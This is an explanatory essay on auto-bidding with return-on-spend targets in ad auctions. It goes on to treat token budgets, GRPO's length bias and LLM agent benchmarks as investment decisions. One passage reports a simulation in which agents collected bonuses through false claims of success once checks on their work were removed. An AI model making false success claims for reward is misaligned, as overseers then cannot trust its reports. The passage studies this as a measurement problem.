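When someone searches the web or opens a page, the advertising platform may auction an impression, which is the chance to show that person an advertisement. Advertisers used to choose their own bids for each group of keywords. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes how software now sets the bids. The advertiser states a goal and some limits, and the software turns them into a bid for each auction by predicting how well the advertisement will perform. According to *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), this is now the prevalent way to manage advertising campaigns.

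The advertiser usually sets a budget and a target. In an example from Google's *About Search Ads 360 Target ROAS bidding*, an online shoe shop wants $5 of sales for every $1 it spends on advertising, so it sets a target of 500%. Other advertisers set a maximum average cost per conversion, where a conversion is a sale, a sign-up or another action they want from customers. If every conversion is worth $20, a limit of $10 per conversion is the same as a return target of 200%.

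Let vⱼ be the value of impression j and pⱼ its price, and let xⱼ be 1 if the software wins it and 0 if not. With a target τ and a budget B, the standard problem is

maximise Σxⱼvⱼ subject to Σxⱼvⱼ ≥ τ × Σxⱼpⱼ and Σxⱼpⱼ ≤ B.

Researchers still start from this problem. *HOBA* (2026), for instance, uses it with the target inverted into a maximum cost per unit of value.

Software that solves this problem is a value maximiser. A profit maximiser would maximise Σxⱼ(vⱼ − pⱼ) and would not buy any impression that costs more than it is worth. A value maximiser's objective does not subtract spending, so spending matters only when it reaches one of the limits.

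The software doesn't maximise the return itself, because it could do that by buying only the cheapest impression. *AiAds* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which describes the advertising system at the Chinese search company Baidu, calls maximising the return "not sensible" without a further requirement.

### How cheap impressions pay for expensive ones

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so a profit maximiser can bid what the impression is worth and win whenever the price is below that value. A value maximiser can do better by bidding more than that.

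Suppose the target is 1 and the software can buy six impressions, each worth 10, at different prices.

| Price | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on this impression | 8 | 5 | 1 | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| Total value minus total spending so far | 8 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

A profit maximiser buys the first three and earns 14. A value maximiser that bought only those three would have an average return of about 1.9 (30/16), above its target of 1, so it also buys the other three at a total loss of 14, which brings the average down to exactly 1. To win all six, it has to bid just over 17 for each, or 1.7 times their value.

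The same reasoning gives a general bidding rule. Let α be the extra value the software could obtain with one more unit of slack. If the budget is large enough not to matter, an impression is worth buying when

v + α(v/τ − p) > 0, or p < v × (1/τ + 1/α).

The right-hand side is the best bid, so the software multiplies the value of every impression by the same number. (Aggarwal and colleagues write τ where this formula has 1/τ, because in that part of the survey τ is the highest cost per unit of value.) Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, interpret this multiplier as a threshold for the marginal return. At a multiplier of 1.7, the software buys any impression that brings back at least 1/1.7 = 0.59 per unit spent.

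Real bidding software has no access to future prices, so it has to adjust its bid multiplier as it goes. Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang (2022), in *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers*, give a simple method for a target of 1 and values between 0 and 1. The software bids v × (1 + 1/λ), where v is the value of the ad slot and λ starts at 1, so its first bid is twice the value. After each of T auctions, it multiplies λ by exp(−g/√T), where g is the value won in that auction minus the price paid. With 10,000 auctions, the bid multiplier rises from 2 to 2.65 if total value won exceeds total spending by 50, and falls to 1.61 if spending exceeds value by 50.

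Feng and colleagues prove that the software can miss the target by at most 2√T log T in total over T auctions. For a million auctions, that is about 0.028 per auction. Another version of the software first bids to build up slack and then always meets the target.

The proof assumes that the software has each impression's value before it bids. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) drops this assumption, because the value may not be known until some time after the auction. If the software's predictions are 25% too high, a campaign that appears to return its target of 2 actually returns 1.6.

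### The most profitable target

Suppose an advertiser spends s on the best available impressions and earns a gross margin (sales minus the cost of the goods) of 60√s. Its profit, 60√s − s, is highest when 30/√s = 1, so it should spend 900. The gross margin is then 1,800, the profit is 900 and the average return is 2.

A value maximiser spends until the average return, 60/√s, falls to the target, so s = (60/τ)².

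| Target | Spending | Gross margin | Profit | Return on the last unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 800 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,200 | 800 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 225 | 900 | 675 | 2 |

With a target of 1, the advertiser always gets its money back but makes no profit. Raising the target from 2 to 4 reduces profit by a quarter. Dinkelbach's equivalence doesn't determine which target the advertiser should set, because it concerns agents that maximise a ratio.

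The best target depends on how quickly returns diminish. If 1% more spending always adds β% to the gross margin, the last unit spent returns β times the average. Profit is highest when the last unit returns 1, so the best target for the average return is 1/β. The next table compares three advertisers that should each spend 900 but whose returns diminish at different speeds.

| Gross margin added by 1% more spending | Best target | Profit at the best target | Profit at a target of 2 |
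|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 4 | 2,700 | 2,268 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.8% | 1.25 | 225 | 86 |

An advertiser that runs all three as separate campaigns with a target of 2 has the same problem as a company that judges every division by ROI. The last unit spent returns 0.5 in the first campaign and 1.6 in the third, so moving money from the first to the third would raise profit.

Advertisers rarely know β, because their records show the average return. Kevel, which sells advertising software, recommends first running a campaign without a return target, then using its average return as a guide to setting one. But in the example, an advertiser that has been spending 3,600 would find an average return of 1, set a target of 1 and continue to make no profit.

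To find the best target, the advertiser has to change it and compare the results. Lowering the target from 3 to 2 adds 500 to spending and 600 to gross margin, so it is worthwhile. Lowering it again to 1.5 adds 700 to spending but only 600 to gross margin. In the note *test your PROFIT curve*, advertising practitioner Nils Rooijmans recommends tests of this kind and warns that the curve differs between accounts, campaigns and periods, so a result from December may be wrong by February.

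A profit maximiser would stop at 900 without needing β in advance, because it would reject any impression that cost more than it was worth. But it would require the monetary value of each conversion.

The advertiser also has to decide what counts as value. The shoe shop's target of 500% refers to sales. If its gross margin is 40% of sales, each $1 of advertising brings in $2 of margin. If the margin is 15%, each $1 brings in only 75 cents, and the shop loses money while meeting its target. Some of these sales would have happened without the advertisement. If half would have, the margin gained from each $1 of advertising in the 40% case falls from $2 to $1.

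### When the budget runs out first

A tight budget can make up for a target that is too low. With a target of 1 and a budget of 400, the software in the standard problem spends the 400 on the best impressions. The average return is 3 and the profit is 800, compared with no profit if the budget were unlimited.

In August 2026, Google began to change how its software treats campaigns limited by their budgets. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion that has been paying only $5 because its budget runs out first. After the change, the cost moves towards $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. If the campaign spends its full $1,000 budget, its conversions fall from 200 towards 100.

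A bidder maximising conversions within a $1,000 budget would not choose 100 conversions over 200. For these campaigns, the software now treats the target more as a figure to reach than as a limit, so the standard problem no longer describes it well. Google has not published how the software does this. Vallaeys, who runs a company that sells tools for managing Google campaigns, suggests in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient* that it may bid higher in the same auctions or enter less promising ones.

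Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* explains that the old behaviour made results unpredictable when advertisers changed their budgets. In the example, raising the budget from 400 to 1,600 would have cut the average return from 3 to 1.5, even though the target stayed at 1. The new behaviour should keep the return near the target at any budget, but only by removing the higher return that advertisers used to get on small budgets.

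Google also states that the change won't directly increase spending, because budget limits still apply. But advertisers could pay more for each conversion within the same budget, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026) predicted they would. They can avoid this by setting the target at $5, or by choosing a strategy that spends the whole budget without a target. Google does not adjust targets for them, so those who do nothing are most at risk of paying more.

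Google also advises advertisers to keep their budgets well above their usual spending. The target alone then determines how much the software spends. The advertiser with a target of 1 would spend 3,600 and make no profit.

The platform receives whatever the advertiser spends. Li and Tang point out that it also supplies the bidding software, predicts the values and designs the auction, while the advertiser chooses only the goals and limits. Lowering the target from 2 to 1.5 in the example would raise the platform's revenue from 900 to 1,600 and reduce the advertiser's profit by 100. Outbrain's *What is the New Target ROAS Conversion Bid Strategy*, a help page from another advertising platform, advises advertisers who are happy with their results but want more volume to lower their target. Lowering the target increases volume but may not increase profit.

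Platforms can also write their own interests into the software. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for testing bidding methods, can require that the platform's total revenue not fall below that of a baseline strategy. Competition limits how far a platform can favor itself. Yang and colleagues observe that advertisers move their budgets to the platforms that give them the best returns, so a platform has to keep those returns competitive.

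### Markets where every bidder has a target

When value maximisers compete, impressions can go to advertisers who value them little. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two advertisers and two second-price auctions. In a version with round numbers, both advertisers have a return target of 1 and no budget limit.

| | First impression | Second impression |
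|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser A | 100 | 1 |
| Value to advertiser B | 0 | 100 |

A wins the first impression for nothing, because it is worth nothing to B. That gives A slack of 100, so it can multiply its values by 150 and bid 150 for the second impression. B bids 100 and loses. A pays 100 for an impression worth 1 to it, but its total value of 101 covers its spending. B can't outbid A without paying more than 100 for an impression worth 100, so neither bidder has a reason to change its bids.

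The total value is 101, when it could have been 200. A makes a profit of 1. A profit maximiser in A's place would have left the second impression to B and made 100. The platform collects 100 instead of at most 1.

Researchers measure efficiency by adding up the most that each advertiser could pay for what it wins without breaking its target or budget. With targets of 1 and no budgets, this is the total value. Deng and colleagues credit Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta with proving in 2019 that a second-price auction achieves at least half of the highest possible total, and the example shows that the total can fall almost that low.

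Deng and colleagues raise this guarantee by adding a boost of c times the advertiser's value to each bid. The platform ranks bidders by bid plus boost, and subtracts the winner's boost from the price. With c = 1, B's bid plus boost for the second impression is 200. A would have to pay 200 − 1 = 199 to win, more than its total value of 101, so B gets the impression. If the first impression were worth 200 to A, A could afford the 199 and would again take both. The total value would be 201 out of a possible 300.

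The guaranteed share is (c + 1)/(c + 2), which approaches 100% as c grows. The platform's revenue approaches zero at the same time, because it subtracts the boosts from what winners pay. In tests on data, Deng and colleagues found that a well-chosen boost can raise both total value and revenue, but too large a boost may reduce revenue. The platform also needs good estimates of the advertisers' values to use this method.

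A first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids, removes the problem if each advertiser uses one multiplier for all its bids. A bidder with a multiplier above 1 would pay more than the value of everything it won, so it could not build up slack. But if A can bid separately in each auction, it can bid almost nothing for the first impression and use the slack on the second, as before. The table gives the guaranteed share of the highest possible total when advertisers have targets but no budgets.

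| Auction | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Second-price | 50% |
| Second-price with boosts, c = 1 | 67% |
| Second-price with boosts, c = 4 | 83% |
| First-price, one multiplier per bidder | 100% |
| First-price, separate bids | 50% |
| Randomised first-price, two bidders | 56% |

Budgets can make the outcome worse. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (Liaw, Mehta and Zhu, 2023) shows that a first-price auction with n bidders may then achieve only 1/n of the best total. If no single impression is worth more to a bidder than its whole budget, the guarantee returns to 50%, but only if bidders can bid separately on each impression. When a bidder uses one multiplier for all its bids, raising it enough to win one more impression may also win several others that the bidder can't afford.

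All these figures describe the worst case, and actual markets may do much better. Aggarwal and colleagues report a simulation on artificial data in which first-price auctions produced the most total value, whether or not bidders used a single multiplier.

An efficient auction can leave advertisers with no profit. If A and B each bid their full values in the first-price auction, the platform collects all 200 of the total value. Whenever advertisers spend as much as their targets or budgets allow, the platform's revenue equals the efficiency measure. An advertiser whose target is its break-even return then makes no profit.

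### Reasons to misstate a target

Advertisers may report a target that differs from their true limit. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding*, consider a platform that enters each advertiser's cost limit as its bid in a series of second-price auctions. An advertiser willing to pay an average of at most 4 per conversion faces a top rival bid of 5 in one auction and 1 in another. If it reports 4, it wins only the second auction and pays 1. If it reports 6, it wins both at an average price of 3, which is within its true limit. If each conversion is worth 8, its profit rises from 7 to 10.

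More capable software would have won both auctions on an honest report of 4 by using the slack from the cheap one. Li and colleagues prove that, for advertisers who want as many conversions as possible, honest reporting is always best only if the average cost per conversion equals the reported limit. Otherwise, an advertiser whose conversions cost less than its limit might get more of them by reporting a higher limit. Their model has no budgets, but the result may be another reason for Google to bring actual costs closer to the stated targets.

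It is harder to get honest reports from advertisers who want profit. In the earlier example, an advertiser that would accept any return above 1 earns nothing by reporting 1 and 900 by reporting 2. Li and colleagues show that if the platform doesn't know what a conversion is worth, only trivial arrangements give such an advertiser a reason to report honestly.

Other bidders' reactions complicate the choice further. In a second-price auction, a change in one advertiser's bids alters the prices its rivals pay, and so how much slack their return targets leave them to use in other auctions. Li and Tang construct a market in which an advertiser gets more value by raising its return target, once all bidders have adjusted. This is surprising because a stricter target makes the software bid less.

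These reactions can also mislead the platform. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (2024) considers a platform that switches from second-price to first-price auctions while competing with another platform. Its revenue rises or stays the same at first, because advertisers have not yet changed their targets. Once they notice that they are getting less value there, they may move their spending to the other, cheaper platform. Revenue can then fall below its original level, a decline that a short experiment would miss.

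### Evidence on advertisers' profits

There is little field evidence on how return targets affect profit. Yang and colleagues report that a new system improved advertisers' results, users' experience and Baidu's revenue in experiments on Baidu's live traffic. But the system also changed how Baidu matched advertisements to searches and composed them, so the results don't isolate the effect of the bidding target. The evidence is also not independent, because Baidu ran the experiments itself.

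*Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) uses a large field experiment on Facebook and Instagram to show that advertisers differ in how well they generate returns from advertising. A single return target is therefore unlikely to suit them all, although the experiment did not test such targets.

The closest figures on profit come from advertisers who began reporting profit to the software instead of sales. TrueROAS's *Profit Bidding* cites a Google figure of 15% more profit per campaign on average, and a shop owner who reported 25% more profit on 18% less revenue. The direction of these changes fits the theory, since software that counts sales treats high-margin and low-margin products alike. But TrueROAS sells profit-tracking software, and it warns that companies don't publish the cases where nothing changed.

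### Why advertisers use ratio targets

Aggarwal and colleagues point out that bidding software that maximises profit requires a money value for each result, which advertisers can find hard to provide. A charity may be unable to say what a newsletter sign-up is worth, but it can decide to pay no more than $3 on average. It can then check whether the software met that limit by dividing its bill by the number of sign-ups, but it would have no comparably simple way to check whether the software had maximised profit.

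With a return target, the software needs only relative values. If an advertiser doubles every value it reports and also doubles the target, the software makes the same bids. But the charity still has to choose the $3 limit, and choosing it well requires knowing what a sign-up is worth and how quickly the cost rises with volume. A ratio target is therefore easier to set than a monetary value mainly for an advertiser that will accept a reasonable limit instead of the best one.

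Some advertisers may really want a minimum return. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Golrezaei and colleagues, which found that some buyers of online advertising behave as though they require one. Aggarwal and colleagues also describe an informal explanation, in which managers delegate advertising to the marketing department and tell it to maximise sales within clear limits to reduce the risk of overspending.

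A target can also protect a profit-maximising advertiser from the platform. Perlroth and Mehta (2023), as summarised in the survey, study a platform that can change the auction rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising the minimum price. They find that the advertiser then prefers software with a target to software that bids according to the value of each impression.

In the example of six impressions worth 10 each, a profit maximiser buys the first three for 2 + 5 + 9 = 16. If the platform raises the first price from 2 to 9, the bidder still buys all three, because each costs less than 10, and the platform collects 23. A value maximiser with a target return of 1.8 also buys the first three for 16 at the original prices. After the increase, those three would return only 30/23 = 1.3, so it buys just the one that costs 5. The platform's revenue falls from 16 to 5, so the platform has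 a reason not to raise the price.

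## Experiments on language models

A language model writes its reasoning and its answer in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word, and each token uses computing power that the user pays for. Deciding how long to reason about a task is therefore a small investment decision made with someone else's money, as when bidding software spends an advertiser's budget. A badly chosen objective can distort this decision just as it distorts a manager's choice of projects.

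### Success per token and value minus cost

Suppose a model can make a short attempt at a task or a long one. A solved task is worth 1 to the user, and 1,000 tokens cost 0.02.

| | Short attempt | Long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of solving the task | 40% | 80% |
| Tasks solved per 1,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Cost | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Value minus cost | 0.38 | 0.72 |

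An agent that maximises success per token makes the short attempt, which leaves the user 0.34 worse off per task than the long attempt would. By Dinkelbach's equivalence, the agent acts as though 1,000 tokens cost 0.40, twenty times the real price. The long attempt uses 3,000 more tokens and solves 0.40 more tasks on average, so it is worthwhile at any price below 0.13 per 1,000 tokens.

As with capital, the ratio is the right guide if tokens are scarce and tasks are plentiful, since 4 million tokens solve 1,600 tasks in short attempts but only 800 in long ones. The example also assumes that repeating a short attempt doesn't help, perhaps because the same tasks fail every time. If each short attempt had an independent 40% chance of success and a checker could recognise a solution, four attempts per task would solve 87% of tasks and use as many tokens as one long attempt.

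*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports an experiment in which return and residual income can disagree. It used 60 office tasks of four types, such as scheduling a meeting or finding an answer in documents, with values from 1 to 5. In one condition, a small model attempted each task once. In the other, software sent the three more valuable types to a larger model, let it reason for longer, and gave any failed task a second try. Su assumed that the larger model cost four times as much per token. In the table, one unit of cost is 1,000 small-model tokens, and the value per task is calculated from the success rate on each type.

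| | Tasks solved | Value per task | Cost units per task | Value per cost unit | Value minus cost at 0.02 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 90% | 2.95 | 0.82 | 3.6 | 2.93 |
| Larger model and retries | 100% | 3.25 | 3.96 | 0.8 | 3.17 |

Value per unit of cost falls by more than three quarters at any price, but value minus cost rises if a unit costs less than about 0.10. Su's ROI figures fall by a similar factor, from 6.64 to 1.62, though they are higher than these totals imply, perhaps because they average the ratios of individual tasks. Su calculates that the extra spending would have raised ROI only if the small model had solved fewer than 21% of the tasks. A user who cares about value minus cost could gain from the extra spending even if the small model had solved many more.

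Much of the extra spending was still wasteful. The whole gain came from the 15 scheduling tasks, where success rose from 60% to 100%. The software also sent 30 other tasks to the larger model, although the small one had already solved every task of those types. The experiment had one run per condition, and only one type of task was difficult enough to show a difference, so it gives little evidence of how much a larger model helps in general.

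Su also ran a simulation in which equations, rather than language models, determined how an agent responded to bonuses. Removing the checks on the agent's work raised the ROI on computing resources by 14.0% but lowered the principal's net value by 8.7%, because the principal paid more bonuses for false claims of success. A team that watched only ROI would have removed the checks. In both studies, though, Su calculated ROI afterwards and never gave it to the language models as a goal.

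### How GRPO weights long and short answers

Many developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and a checker typically gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lowers the probability of those in the worse ones.

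For answer i, with reward Rᵢ and a length of Lᵢ tokens, GRPO gives each token the weight

(Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards × Lᵢ).

If two of four answers are right, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1 before the division by length. The last column shows the weights without dividing by the standard deviation or the length.

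| Answer | Length | GRPO weight per token | Weight without the divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| Right | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.010 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.5 |

GRPO divides a wrong answer's penalty among its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 100-token one. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more than long ones, and the model's wrong answers may grow longer. Among right answers, the division favours short ones.

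Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while studying how to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They argue that the division by length may partly explain why the model's answers grew steadily longer during training, a trend many researchers took as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division in several popular open-source versions of an older training method, PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

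GRPO's weights resemble a return on investment (ROI) because they divide a result by the amount of a resource used, in this case tokens. A longer wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token, much as a loss-making division can raise its ROI by adding an investment that loses proportionally less.

Unlike a return target, GRPO does not reward the model for maximising right answers per token. An agent with that objective would keep its wrong answers as short as possible, since their tokens add to the total without producing a right answer. It would also always prefer a right answer of 100 tokens to one of 1,000. Under GRPO, if all the answers to a question are right, each reward equals the group's average, so every weight is zero and the model learns no preference for the shorter ones. Dividing by answer length changes how strongly training responds to each answer, but the reward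 does not include a penalty for the tokens used.

### The correction and the size of the effect

Liu and colleagues propose a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that removes both divisions. The penalty on each token in a wrong answer then no longer depends on the answer's length, as in the last column of the table. Removing the division by the standard deviation corrects a separate bias, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

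Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing longer and used fewer tokens without weakening the model's reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it when answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction reduces bias but makes training updates more variable.

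Other measurements of the lengthening are indirect or show only a small effect. *R²PO* (2026), which proposes a different training method, compared a model before and after 100 steps of GRPO on 100 school-level maths problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, or 5%, while right answers stayed at about 212. This growth may have another cause, because as a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may take longer to answer under any training method. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO on the same questions, as Liu and colleagues did, is a better test.

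*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. This fits the explanation, but leaving out the wrong answers changes more about the training than the effect of their lengths. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether the bias explained its own results on how training with right or wrong answers affects performance. The results followed the same pattern with Dr. GRPO, so the bias did not explain them.

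Researchers also disagree about how much the bias matters. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that its effect in GRPO is "not very significant", because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. They find a larger effect in GSPO, a related method. To keep training stable, GSPO ignores many tokens whose probabilities have changed too much, and more of these tokens come from wrong answers than from right ones. Right answers then dominate the updates, so the preference for short right answers has more effect than it does in GRPO. They trained the same model with each method under otherwise identical settings, and its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

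The same division can therefore lengthen or shorten a model's answers, depending on which answers dominate training. Length also depends on the training problems. In another test with GSPO, answers became much shorter when the model trained on one set of problems but longer when the researchers added a set that required more complex reasoning.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) offer a further reason why the effect differs between studies in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, its wrong answers were much longer than its right ones, and training was unstable. A second model trained stably. The standard deviation of answer lengths to the same question was 1.10 times the average in the first model and 0.45 times in the second. Dividing by length changes the relative weights of a model's answers by at most about a fifth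 if they range from 900 to 1,100 tokens, but by up to tenfold if they range from 200 to 2,000.

### Charging for tokens during training

Developers who want shorter answers can include a penalty for tokens in the reward, which makes the reward resemble residual income. Nohara and colleagues trained models with several similar rules and varied how strongly each one favoured short answers. Accuracy often rose with average answer length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer when trained with a penalty, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens when trained without one.

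Beyond the length at which accuracy peaks, shortening answers raises both success per token and value minus cost, so the choice between the two measures matters only below that length. The peak also depends on the problems. On the harder 2025 competition, the same model's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 21.5% as its answers became longer, with no peak in the range tested.

The best length of reasoning also depends on how the user chooses an answer. Nohara and colleagues found that even where average accuracy stopped improving, the most common answer to each question kept getting more accurate with length. For example, suppose a model with short reasoning gets one question right in 90% of its attempts and another in 30%, and gives the same wrong answer to the second question in half of its attempts. Longer reasoning changes the success rates to 60% and 40%, but the wrong answers now vary so much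 that none is as common as the right one. Average accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, but a user who takes the most common answer gets both questions right instead of one. Such a user may gain from longer reasoning but has to pay for many attempts.

The form of the charge matters too. Nohara and colleagues tested a rule that multiplies the charge for tokens by the model's success rate on the question. If 1,000 tokens cost 0.02 on a question the model always solves, they cost 0.002 on one it solves a tenth of the time, although the user's bill is the same. Even without this discount, a charge at the real price would let the model reason longer about a hard question whenever the extra chance of success justified it.

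*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses a rule that charges only right answers for their tokens and gives wrong answers zero, much as a head office might charge for capital only when a project succeeds. Suppose half the answers in a GRPO group are right, and these average 1,000 tokens. The average charge across the group is then equivalent to 500 tokens, so training penalises a right answer of average length as if it were 500 tokens too long. If 1,000 tokens cost 0.02, a right answer of that length earns 0.98 and a wrong one earns 0. The user pays 0.02 for either, so the reward understates the advantage of being right, by more as answers get longer.

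Shrivastava and colleagues introduced Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) in 2025. It generates more answers than it needs and trains only on those that rank highest on a chosen measure. In one version, the measure is a true ratio, reward per token, so a right answer of 1,000 tokens ranks above one of 4,000, and every wrong answer ranks last. Another version keeps the shortest answers. When Nohara and colleagues tried this second version on two models, the models' answers became longer. They suspect that the method discards long wrong answers, so training cannot discourage them. They did not test the version that ranks by reward per token.

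### Telling coding agents their budget

Instead of charging for tokens, a user can set a limit and tell the agent what it is. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) separately tested the effects of enforcing a limit and stating it. The agents repaired short computer programs. On each turn, the model submitted a complete program and was told how many hidden tests the program had passed. Most runs used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a freely available model.

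The main experiment ran each of 136 tasks four times under five conditions. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. In some conditions, the instructions contained a sentence giving the total budget and explaining that all tokens counted towards it. The placebo was a sentence of similar length that described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations.

| Limit | Added sentence | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
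|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enforced | None | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Not enforced | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Enforced | None | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Enforced | Placebo | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Enforced | Budget | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Agents that knew their budget solved fewer tasks than agents with the placebo, a difference of −2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 0.7). Under a tighter limit, the difference was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2). Updating the agent on its remaining budget after every turn made no clear difference, and other wordings did no better than the original.

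Compared with an enforced limit and no added sentence, stating the budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points, but adding an irrelevant sentence as a placebo raised it by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, the first result would have looked like a benefit of knowing the budget. Nabi and colleagues think the model may respond to any extra sentence in its instructions. Since they tried only one placebo, they can't rule out that its mention of an evaluation changed the model's behaviour.

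Su's experiment included a similar test of wording. The small model's success rate was 90.0% without being told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, and 86.7% when it was told this, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

The agents in Nabi and colleagues' experiment had few ways to use the information. Each turn required a complete program of limited length, so an agent could save tokens only by writing less. An agent working on a large software project also chooses which files to read and which tests to run, and it might plan these steps better if it knew its budget. Nabi and colleagues had hoped to test a leading commercial model on such tasks but lacked the funds.

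Enforcing the limit mattered far more than announcing it. Enforcement cut tokens per solved task by more than 90%, but also reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points. The limit clearly improves success per token, but whether it improves value minus cost depends on the price of tokens. If a solved task is worth 1, the limit loses 0.20 of value per run and saves 9,458 tokens, so it is worthwhile only if 1,000 tokens cost more than about 0.021. At a price of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the user would do slightly better without the limit, netting 0.533 per run instead of 0.522. At a price of 0.001, the user would net 0.725 without the limit and 0.534 with it.

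A limit above 1,532 tokens might work better than either that limit or no enforced limit. A quarter of the runs without an enforced limit reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs probably used most of the tokens in that condition. A looser limit could stop them early while still allowing repairs that need a third or fourth attempt. In a smaller test on 18 other tasks, the success rate was 63.0% when the limit allowed about one attempt, 70.8% when it allowed about two, and 82.4% when it allowed about four.

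No single limit suits every model. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solved 11.1% of tasks without an enforced limit and none under any of the limits tested.

### Language models as finance chiefs

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put language models in charge of a simulated consumer lending company that starts with $15 million in cash and runs for 132 months. Each month the model can look up information, such as the cash balance or market conditions, before taking one action. It can update the accounts, try to raise capital, or do nothing. New capital takes one to six months to arrive, and an economic downturn begins about a third of the way through.

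If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise the final score is

5 × last year's revenue + cash − $5,000 × number of times the model looked up information.

Two finance professionals, with at least 8 and 14 years' experience, did the same task. The table lists them alongside seven of the eleven models.

| | Runs that survived | Average score ($m) | Capital raised ($m) | Final cash ($m) |
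|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 152.2 | 207.1 | 136.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 92.4 | 65.3 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 | 73.0 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 61.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 20.0 | 31.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 16.1 | 26.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 25.9 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0 | 1.7 | −2.6 |

The other four models did not survive any of their runs. Han and colleagues report that the models survived only 16% of runs, which appears to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models sometimes beat large ones. For example, Qwen3.5-9B did far better than a Qwen3.5 model more than forty times its size. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so later models may score differently.

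A company can fail in such a test because the model lacks skill or because the model's objective is misleading. The bankruptcies seem to result from a lack of skill, since running out of cash gives the worst possible score. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99.1% of months, and Qwen3.5-397B made many forecasts but never updated the accounts. The charge for looking up information doesn't explain this passivity, because three lookups a month for the whole simulation would cost about $2 million, much less than any surviving company's score.

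The survivors' scores are harder to interpret because the formula contains no capital charge. If a company raises $10 million shortly before the end and leaves it in the bank, its score rises by $10 million. The formula doesn't subtract outstanding debt or the new shareholders' claim on the company, so the original owners may be no better off. Cash made up about 90% of the professionals' final score, and they had raised more capital than the company was worth at the end by the benchmark's formula. Building up cash before the downturn was sensible because it kept the company alive, but the score can't show whether they raised more than the owners would have wanted.

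### Language models as chief executives

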